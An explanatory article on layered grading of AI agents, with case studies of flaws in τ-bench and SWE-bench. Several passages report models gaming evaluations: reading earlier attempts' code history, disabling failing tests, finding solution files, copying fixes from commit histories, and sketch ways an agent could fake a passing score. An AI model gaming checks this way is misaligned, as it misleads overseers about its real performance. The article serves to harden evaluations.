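# Defence in depth for AI evaluation: combining deterministic checks, rubrics, human calibration and adversarial tests

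## Four kinds of check and the errors each can make

To evaluate an AI system, someone gives it an input and applies a rule to the output to decide whether the system did well. A program, another AI model or a person may make that decision, and all of them make mistakes. Defence in depth here means checking the same work in several different ways, so that one check can catch what another misses.

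The approach matters most for agents, which are AI systems that can look things up, call other software and change records over many steps, as well as answer questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the vocabulary. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. An attempt is one run at a task (Anthropic calls it a "trial"), and evaluators usually make several because models behave differently from run to run. The transcript is the full record of an attempt, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The final state is what the attempt leaves behind in the test environment, such as whether the database holds a reservation after a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight. A grader scores the transcript or the final state, and one task can have several graders.

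A grader makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that should fail, and a false rejection when it fails an output that should pass. Its sensitivity is the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. If an agent makes 100 attempts, 60 of them acceptable, and the grader accepts 54 of the acceptable ones and 8 of the other 40, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. The reported pass rate is 62%, close to the true 60%, even though 14 verdicts are wrong, so a plausible pass rate is weak evidence that the grader works.

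False rejections can distort a score badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found that the grader had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were too random to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes, but the team had also switched to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent), so the 53-point gain can't all be attributed to the grader.

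### One refund, four checks

Anthropic illustrates its advice with a support agent that must handle a frustrated customer's refund, which must not exceed 100 dollars. Suppose the shop owes this customer 80 dollars.

The simplest grader is a few lines of code that run after the conversation ends and check the database for a refund in this customer's name, with the status "processed" and an amount of 100 dollars or less. This check is deterministic, meaning it gives the same verdict each time on the same input. It catches an agent that promises a refund but never issues one, or that refunds 150 dollars. It takes almost no compute to run, but an engineer has to write it and update it when the database changes. An agent that issues the refund but insults the customer will pass. So will an agent that refunds 100 dollars instead of 80, because the code tests only the cap.

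The cap is an invariant, a condition that every acceptable result must satisfy, whatever route the agent took. Another is that no other customer's record changed. Code can also compare the whole final state with one expected answer, such as a database whose only change is a single 80-dollar refund to the original card. This comparison catches side effects that nobody thought to forbid, but it leans towards false rejection because it would fail an agent that gave store credit instead, even if the customer agreed and the shop's policy allowed it. Invariants can allow the store credit, but they catch only what their author thought to write down, so a short list leans towards false acceptance.

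Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. The refund example also shows a limit to that advice. Anthropic's own version requires the agent to verify the customer's identity. A refund to the customer and a refund to an impostor who gave her name could leave identical rows in the database, so only the transcript shows whether the agent checked.

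Code that matches text is especially likely to reject good work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that picks out problem passages in contracts. Its check divides the number of words shared by the agent's passage and a human reviewer's passage by the number of different words in the two together, and requires at least 0.5. An agent that returned only the 15 words that matter from a 40-word passage would score 0.375 and fail. Wahi found that correct extractions failed because they left out boilerplate or skipped text with an ellipsis.

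This sort of matching can't establish whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. For that, evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted, and usually give it to a model judge, a language model that grades the response. Anthropic's rubric for the refund has three criteria: the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. A model judge catches curt or muddled replies that pass the database check, and it can grade wording that nobody predicted. But if it sees only the conversation, it can give full marks to a warm, clear message about a refund that never happened. Its verdict may also change from one run to the next, and each verdict costs more than running code. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when information is missing.

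Code can cover part of that gap by checking the facts in a reply. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), a model judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including relevance and clarity. For data questions, code also extracts the numbers from the answer and compares them with the database.

Evaluators can measure how far to trust the model judge through human calibration. An expert, here perhaps an experienced support manager, regrades a sample of the same conversations, and the evaluators count the disagreements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends doing this with a representative sample wherever scoring is automatic (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Calibration catches errors that run through a whole evaluation, such as when a judge scores long apologies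 as clear explanations. With enough expert labels, evaluators can also use a formula to correct the judge's overall score.

Expert review is slow and expensive, so the sample stays small and can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 200, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 78% of the time. A manager who reads the conversations without checking the database will also believe, as readily as the model judge did, that the missing refund was issued. Experts can disagree too. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict.

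The fourth check is an adversarial test of the graders, in which someone tries to get a passing score without doing the task, here refunding the customer. The tester might begin with an agent that only announces the refund. The model judge accepts this, but the database check rejects it. Next the tester has the agent write a row marked "processed" straight into the refunds table without sending any money, and both graders accept. An agent that does nothing might also pass the database check if a refund from an earlier attempt is still there. Anthropic saw a problem of this kind in some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history of previous attempts.

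Each successful attack exposes a flaw to repair, a process evaluators call hardening. In this case, it might mean consulting the payment provider's records or wiping the database between attempts. Models also find such flaws unprompted. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that search for benchmark answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files in the test environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found several cases, which human reviewers confirmed, of models gaming the grader or obtaining solutions. Its parent agency, NIST, recommends checking transcripts for cheating and closing loopholes in task design.

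These attacks don't test for false rejection, and hardening a check against them can make false rejection worse. A check that requires the payment provider's confirmation will fail a genuine refund if the confirmation arrives late. A reference solution, which is a known correct output, guards against this by showing that the task is possible and that the graders accept a right answer. Adversarial testing also takes skilled labour, has to be repeated whenever the grader changes or a more inventive model arrives, and can't rule out attacks that nobody tried.

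### Adding up the verdicts

Anthropic gives three rules for combining the verdicts of several graders on a task: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or some hybrid of the two. For example, the refund task could have five checks worth 20 points each. One checks that the refund is in the database, another checks that the conversation took no more than ten turns, and the other three each cover one line of the rubric. The weighted rule could then require 80 points, and the hybrid could require the database check plus any three of the other four.

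| Attempt | Check that fails | Every check must pass | At least 80 points | Refund check plus three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund issued and well explained | None | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance |
| The same, but the model judge wrongly finds no empathy | Empathy | False rejection | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance |
| No refund, but a warm message announces one | Refund | Correct rejection | False acceptance | Correct rejection |
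| Refund issued, but the database says "completed" where the check expects "processed" | Refund | False rejection | Correct acceptance | False rejection |

Requiring every check to pass makes false rejection more likely with each grader added. If five graders each wrongly reject 5% of good attempts, and their errors are independent, only 77% of good attempts pass all five. Wahi accepts more false rejections in a system where one model proposes changes to another model's instructions. Code checks each change first, and a model judge sees only the changes that pass, so the judge can reject a change the code allowed but can't restore one the code rejected.

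The weighted total makes false acceptance more likely, because points for politeness can make up for a missing refund. But it keeps information that a single verdict loses. Anthropic points out that an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails at once. That difference justifies reporting partial credit, but not counting the attempt as a pass.

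Under the hybrid, the errors depend on which checks are compulsory. A faulty compulsory check produces false rejections, as in the last row, while an important failure can get through if only optional checks catch it. In the last two rows of the table, the five checks return the same verdicts on a fake refund and on a real one with an unexpected label, so any rule based on them must accept both or reject both, and only a better refund check can tell them apart.

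### Choosing among graders

In its guide, Anthropic sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human, and says all three must be designed to resist cheating. It advises using code where possible, model judges where necessary or where flexibility helps, and people judiciously, for validation. This is largely because code is fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, while human experts set the standard for calibrating model judges. Descript, whose agent edits video, began with manual grading, then turned to model judges with criteria from its product team and periodic calibration by people. The advice is based on experience with Anthropic's own products and its customers', and the guide offers no controlled comparison of different mixtures of graders.

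The International Network's guidance is similar to Anthropic's. It reserves model judges for questions whose answers a program cannot verify, and tells evaluators to weigh them against rule-based graders. It also warns, in a point that bears on "where possible", that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score and away from what they wanted to know. For example, a support team that relied too heavily on code-based checks could test very well whether refunds exist without learning whether customers understand what happened to their money.

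### Trenches, reactors and cheese

Anthropic uses the Swiss cheese model, borrowed from accident prevention, to explain the benefit of combining methods. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, pictured the defences of a hazardous system as slices of cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. One slice is the surgeon signing the correct site when first meeting the patient, and another is a check of that mark in the operating room.

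The Swiss cheese model grew out of defence in depth. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace its first version to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee proposed the cheese image in the early 1990s. The phrase "defence in depth" is older. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, the French and German armies of the First World War used it for deep systems of trenches behind the front line. It seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, at the Hanford plutonium works, and a 1965 letter to Congress from Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors. Under the NRC's glossary entry, *Defense-in-depth*, the approach requires multiple independent and redundant layers, so that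 safety never depends on one alone. Graders are not independent merely because they are different programs.

Besides grading, Anthropic's layers include monitoring of the live product, user feedback and experiments that compare two versions on real traffic. These can reveal problems that no test anticipated, but monitoring and feedback do so only after the problems have reached users, whereas graders can be used before release.

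The Swiss cheese model is an imperfect guide to grading. In the model, a slice can only stop hazards, but an extra grader with the power to reject can also reject good work. Perneger (2005) notes in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, whereas an agent that optimises for a passing score may search for the holes. Perneger also asked 85 people who knew the model well how to make a health system safer in its terms. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers were correct. Evaluators can likewise harden a grader they already use or add one of a different kind.

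## τ-bench: comparing the database with what it should contain

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), one of the most widely used benchmarks for customer service agents, relies almost entirely on the kind of database check described in the refund example. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released it in June 2024. Its code compares the database an agent leaves behind with the one a correct agent would have left. The tasks are public, so outside researchers have examined them closely, and they have found errors that make correct agents fail and others that let incorrect agents pass.

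### How τ-bench grades a conversation

The original release has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ-bench* describes the setup. The airline's database is synthetic, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy on matters such as cancellations and compensation, along with six tools that change records and seven that don't. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they will settle for. This model can't see the agent's tool calls, so the agent has to tell the customer anything that matters.

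The tools enforce only part of the policy. A tool can reject a payment method that belongs to someone else, but the booking tool may accept a bag without checking whether the customer's membership and cabin make it free. The agent has to work out from the policy whether the bag is free.

The conversation ends when the simulated customer decides it is over or the agent has taken 30 actions. Grading then goes as follows:

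1. Code applies the changes that the task's author listed as correct to a fresh copy of the database. The result is the expected database.
2. Code compares it with the database the agent left. A match scores 1 and any difference scores 0.
3. If the author listed text that the customer needs to hear, such as a refund total, code searches the agent's messages for it. This scores 1 if all the text is there and 0 if any is missing.

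The attempt's score is the product of the two results, so it is 1 only if both are 1. The agent may look up any number of records and give its replies in any wording.

The simulated customer's wording varies from run to run, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass^1 is 75% and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The benchmark averages these estimates over all tasks. On the shop tasks at launch, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% but a pass^8 below 25%.

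### An agent that does nothing

In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. A refusal changes no records, so the expected database is the same as the starting database. The task also doesn't require any specific text in the agent's replies. An agent that ends the conversation without replying therefore scores 1 on both the database check and the text check, and passes the task.

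Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), where GPT-4o had scored about 35%, and 6.0% of the shop tasks. Because it behaves the same way on every trial, its pass^k on the airline tasks stays at 38% as k grows, while the scores of agents that attempt the tasks fall.

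The team also tried an agent that outputs all the data. Some tasks leave the database unchanged and require the reply to contain a piece of text, which can be as short as "4". A reply that contains the whole database will contain that text too. This agent passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of shop tasks. In real use, it would show one customer everybody else's records. The database check can't detect this because disclosing records doesn't change the database.

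### A baseline, and evidence of checking

The easiest precaution is to run a do-nothing agent before publishing any scores. Zhu and colleagues include this in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for building or using agent benchmarks. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, which tests general assistants, included a result for a trivial agent.

On Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, 13 of the 26 entries scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing, and the best scored 56%. Those runs cost between 31 cents and 180 dollars each, while a do-nothing agent is free to run. To score below this baseline, an agent must fail some tasks that it would pass by doing nothing, which is possible only if it changes the database or crashes. At least some of the low scorers therefore probably changed records that the answer key leaves unchanged.

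Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't correct the problem, because a careful agent legitimately passes some of the tasks that a silent agent also passes. An agent that passes 24 of the 50 tasks could have passed anywhere from 5 to 24 of the tasks that a silent agent fails. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two groups of tasks separately.

A baseline exposes the flaw, but fixing the tasks requires the grader to look for evidence that the agent checked the policy against the customer's ticket before refusing. The table shows what two extra requirements would do in the non-refundable ticket task, assuming that an agent should fail if it refuses without checking, because it would refuse a refundable ticket too.

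| Attempt | Database unchanged | Plus a ticket lookup in the transcript | Plus a clear refusal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket and explains the refusal | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance |
| Says nothing | False acceptance | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| Refuses without looking | False acceptance | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
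| Looks up the ticket, then promises a refund | False acceptance | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

Both requirements can cause false rejections. If the grader requires one particular lookup tool, it will fail an agent that learned the fare type from another, so it is safer to require only that the fare type appeared in some tool result before the refusal. Text matching is a poor way to recognise the refusal, because a search for "refundable" also matches "non-refundable". A model judge handles this better.

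Evaluators can also catch blind refusals by changing the tasks. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Here, evaluators could give the agent the same request twice, once with a refundable ticket and once without, and count a success only if it handles both correctly. An agent that stays silent or automatically refuses would then fail.

### When the expected database is wrong

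The comparison can also reject good work. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the expected one. An airline might disagree, so this was a false rejection only if the policy's wording counts more than its intention. The benchmark's designers can either accept the new outcome or close the loophole.

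Many other errors are plain mistakes in the answer key. For *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and shop task. One shop task expected the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. An airline task expected a 150-dollar certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows one only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks. Other tasks accepted only one of several valid outcomes. For example, one required a booking with no bags, although a booking with three free bags was equally valid. The team estimates that errors like these capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

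Three airline tasks had an empty list of expected actions, although the right response was to cancel, move or book a flight. The database check would therefore have failed an agent that did the job and passed one that did nothing. So some of the silent agent's 19 passes may come from faulty answer keys rather than from requests that an agent should refuse.

Zhu and colleagues had given τ-bench full marks for verifying its answers and for giving each task a single correct final state, partly because the benchmark's original paper described manual checks. The Amazon audit contradicts both marks. An assessment based on documentation can miss faults that appear only when someone works through the tasks.

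The corrections changed the scores a great deal:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last to first on the airline tasks after the team corrected the answer keys and rewrote vague instructions, so the better keys don't explain the whole rise. The team had found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks gave too little detail. In some, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the grader accepted only one of them.

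Errors by the simulated customer can also spoil an attempt. According to systems-analysis.ru, a manual review of τ²-bench conversations found simulator errors in 47% of 100 airline conversations and 40% of 50 retail ones. In 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, an error was serious enough to affect whether the agent could complete the task.

### Allowing variation while forbidding side effects

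As in the refund example, comparing the whole database catches unforeseen side effects, but it passes all good work only if the task's author lists every acceptable result. Cuadron and colleagues repaired some tasks this way, listing four acceptable results for one rebooking, with 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. A second free choice, such as between two acceptable seats, would raise the number to eight.

Invariants take less work to write. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, shopping and payments, uses code to check what changed between the start and end of a task. Some tests check that the required changes were made. Others check for changes that the task gave the agent no reason to make, which AppWorld calls collateral damage. In the rebooking, such an invariant could allow any number of bags within the allowance, fix the passengers and the payment, and require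 every other reservation to stay unchanged.

Many benchmarks don't check whether an agent also changed something it shouldn't have. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and OSWorld, which tests them on whole computers, check only the parts of the final state that matter to the task. An agent that did what the user asked but also deleted an unrelated file could pass.

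Even a complete comparison covers only what the database contains at the end. It misses a forbidden change that the agent later reverses, or a correct change made before the customer agreed to it. A software fault can also hide an omission. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a re-implementation of the benchmark in a UK government code repository, describes such a fault in τ-bench's newer banking tasks. The original code has no table for one type of report, so the tool that files the report silently saves nothing. The same code produces the expected database, which therefore lacks the report too. An agent that never files the report would still match the expected database, and only a separate check on the agent's actions could catch the omission.

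### Checking the code against a model judge

The Amazon team read every task, which is slow. Evaluators can find suspect verdicts faster by having a model judge grade the same attempts as the code and reading the cases where the two disagree. Ishmam and Marino (2026) made this comparison for web agents in *TIMEWARP*. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, and set the same 231 goals in every design. Code grades each attempt. On attempts by a "teacher" agent, whose successful runs served as training data for other agents, the code and a GPT-5.1 judge agreed 99.87% of the time.

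This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge passed nearly every attempt. The teacher had a human-refined plan and knew the desired outcome, and 757 of its 768 attempts passed. A grader that accepted everything would have agreed with the judge on 98.6% of them. The comparison is good evidence that the code seldom rejects work the judge accepts, but it includes at most 11 failures, too few to establish how well the code catches bad work. Adding attempts known to be failures, including those of a do-nothing agent, would test that directly.

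TimeWarp's shop also generates a unique confirmation code when an order goes through. An agent can't guess this code, so it is much better evidence than a required text like "4".

### What the current version has fixed

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom support tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the work. The errors in the airline and shop tasks remained. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton page, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and recommends a version without them.

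Sierra corrected the tasks themselves in τ³-bench, which it released in March 2026. Its repository page, *τ-Bench*, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, shop and banking tasks. They remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions, replace impossible constraints and specify what the customer will accept when the first choice isn't available. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, credits Amazon's audit and contributions from Anthropic, among others. systems-analysis.ru reports corrections to 27 airline and 26 shop tasks, and adds that Sierra closed loopholes that let agents reach the expected database by unintended routes. Airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points on the models that Sierra reran, so results from before and after the fixes aren't comparable.

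Sierra doesn't list a do-nothing baseline or compulsory lookups among these changes. Both are still needed even with correct answer keys, because a proper refusal leaves the database unchanged. In the Amazon team's corrected version of the delayed-flight task, the agent only has to look up the customer and the reservation, so an agent that does nothing would now pass the database check there too.

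Whether a silent agent still passes may depend on which version of the grader an evaluator runs. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks by the database and the required information alone. In the Inspect Evals version, a model judge also decides whether the agent met goals written in plain language for each airline task. The judge could catch a silent agent if one of those goals is to explain the refusal. GPT-5 scored 58.0% on that version and 62.5% on the public leaderboard. The first figure has a standard error of 7.1 points, so 50 tasks are too few to tell whether the stricter grading made a difference.

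## SWE-bench: unit tests reviewed by engineers and maintainers

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents, also grades the result of an agent's work. It runs the code rather than comparing it with one expected answer, because two programmers who fix the same bug rarely write the same code. An agent's patch (a set of changes to a program) passes if the changed program passes a set of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call one part of a program and check the result. Engineers have since audited the tests, and maintainers of the software have reviewed patches that passed them. Between them, they found that the tests reject some correct patches and accept some faulty ones.

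*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each starts from an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer resolved the issue with a proposed code change, called a pull request, that also added or edited tests. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, then merged the pull request. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

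### Two sets of tests

Each problem comes with two sets of tests, and the agent sees neither:

- **Tests that the fix must make pass.** These fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. The benchmark labels them FAIL_TO_PASS.
- **Tests that must keep passing.** These pass both before and after the human fix, so a failure means that the patch broke something that used to work. The benchmark labels them PASS_TO_PASS.

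A patch has to pass every test in both sets. Unlike on τ-bench, an agent that does nothing scores 0%, because the old code fails the FAIL_TO_PASS tests by definition. The PASS_TO_PASS tests check that the patch preserves existing behaviour, but only behaviour for which the project already had tests.

The human fix serves as the reference solution, but its passing is weak evidence that the tests are fair, since the developer wrote them to confirm that particular fix. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user notices that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether there is an explanation. The tests require a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request. An agent would fail if it made the setting work or worded the warning differently.

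### Screening 1,699 problems

That example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how much its models could do on their own, but had noticed that unfair tests made them look less capable than they were. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the issue gave enough information and whether the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions.

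OpenAI discarded a problem if any of its three ratings on either question was a 2 or a 3, or if it had another major fault. Like requiring every grader to pass an answer, this rule rejects some good problems, but OpenAI accepted that loss to be more confident in the problems that remained.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. About 540 problems remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. It also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase was not only due to easier problems.

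The developers screened mainly for tests that would reject correct patches. They could also report tests that a wrong patch would easily pass, but only in a free-text comment, not on a rating scale.

### Auditing the problems that a strong model failed

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaws they reported.

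The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems. The counts below follow from the percentages that OpenAI gives.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check something that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

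The problem pylint-4551 belongs in the top row. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's structure. In the issue, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name:

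`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The issue never mentions the name `get_annotation`. An agent could do the same job with a function called `read_type_hint`, or by changing an existing function, and produce correct diagrams. But the test file would still try to import `get_annotation` and stop with an import error. None of the tests in that file would run, so the patch would fail before any test had checked a diagram.

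Other tests cover fixes that the task description doesn't mention. In sympy-18199, from a library for symbolic mathematics, the original pull request fixed three faults in one function, but the task describes only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI chose them because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests cause failures, so the sample was bound to contain an unusually high share of problems with unfair tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the 500. The true share is probably higher, because o3 could regularly pass a problem whose tests would reject a different correct patch. An audit of failures is also likely to miss false acceptance, because the model will usually appear to solve problems with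 lenient tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark on many models, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, which is lower than even the 16% figure. Its estimate was partly based on maintainers having merged a fix for every issue. But a merged fix shows only that one solution was good, and the tests may still reject other good solutions. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

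Contamination, where a model has seen the problems or their solutions in training, can hide unfair tests, because a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the human fixes from memory, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports a top score of 97% by September 2026. If that run used the original tests on all 500 problems, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones by remembering, inferring or guessing details that the issues leave out.

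### SWE-bench Pro: putting the missing details in the task

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects, 731 of them public. The problems are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, and their human fixes average 107 lines across four files.

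The designers tried to prevent false rejections like the one in pylint-4551 by giving the agent more information. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and named any new functions or classes that the tests call. For example, one task asks the agent to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. Its requirements say that a function called `stage_from_google_books` must do this. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

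Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That probably explains some of the drop, but an agent without the requirements may also build the wrong thing. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because nobody checked whether the extra failed patches were correct.

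Scores on the public tasks then climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the procedure:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each of the 286 several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
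3. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Both percentages leave out any flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The engineers' labels for the type of flaw overlapped with the agent-assisted review's in 74% of cases, which doesn't measure how often the two reviews agreed on whether a task was broken. The reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own view and before choosing a label.

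OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests were too strict, its description was incomplete or misleading, or its tests checked too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers chose this last flaw as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. No other flaw differed as much between the two reviews, which suggests that the AI agents were less likely than people to notice what a test didn't check.

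OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, measured the errors of SWE-bench Pro's tests on a random sample of 30 tasks, VentureBeat reports. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, and a model judged whether each patch solved the problem. Measured against these judgments, the tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Random sampling avoids the bias towards difficult tasks, but 30 tasks is a small sample, the judge also makes mistakes,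 and Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result.

### Asking maintainers whether they would merge

Maintainers may not want a patch even if it does everything the issue asks, for example because it repeats code from elsewhere in the project. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. An earlier comparison by METR (2025) covered only 18 issues, and METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

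For the new study, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't reveal who had written each patch, but it acknowledges that the style might have given this away. The projects' usual automatic checks weren't available, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests.

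Maintainers also make inconsistent decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

The other 32% were not necessarily bad. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points. Standards may also have changed since the original decision, and the first reviewers had the benefit of talking with the author. Still, the result falls well short of Anthropic's ideal that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict. If an evaluator treated one maintainer's decision as the truth, an ordinary human patch would fail about a third of the time.

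### How METR adjusted for noise

METR divides the maintainers' acceptance rate for a model's patches by 68%, the rate for human patches. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. A model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score. Afterwards it was 24.2 points below, with a standard error of 2.7. Since the adjustment only divides one rate by 0.68, the two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them:

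| Average for the five models | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | about 58% |
| A maintainer would merge it, before adjustment | about 23% |
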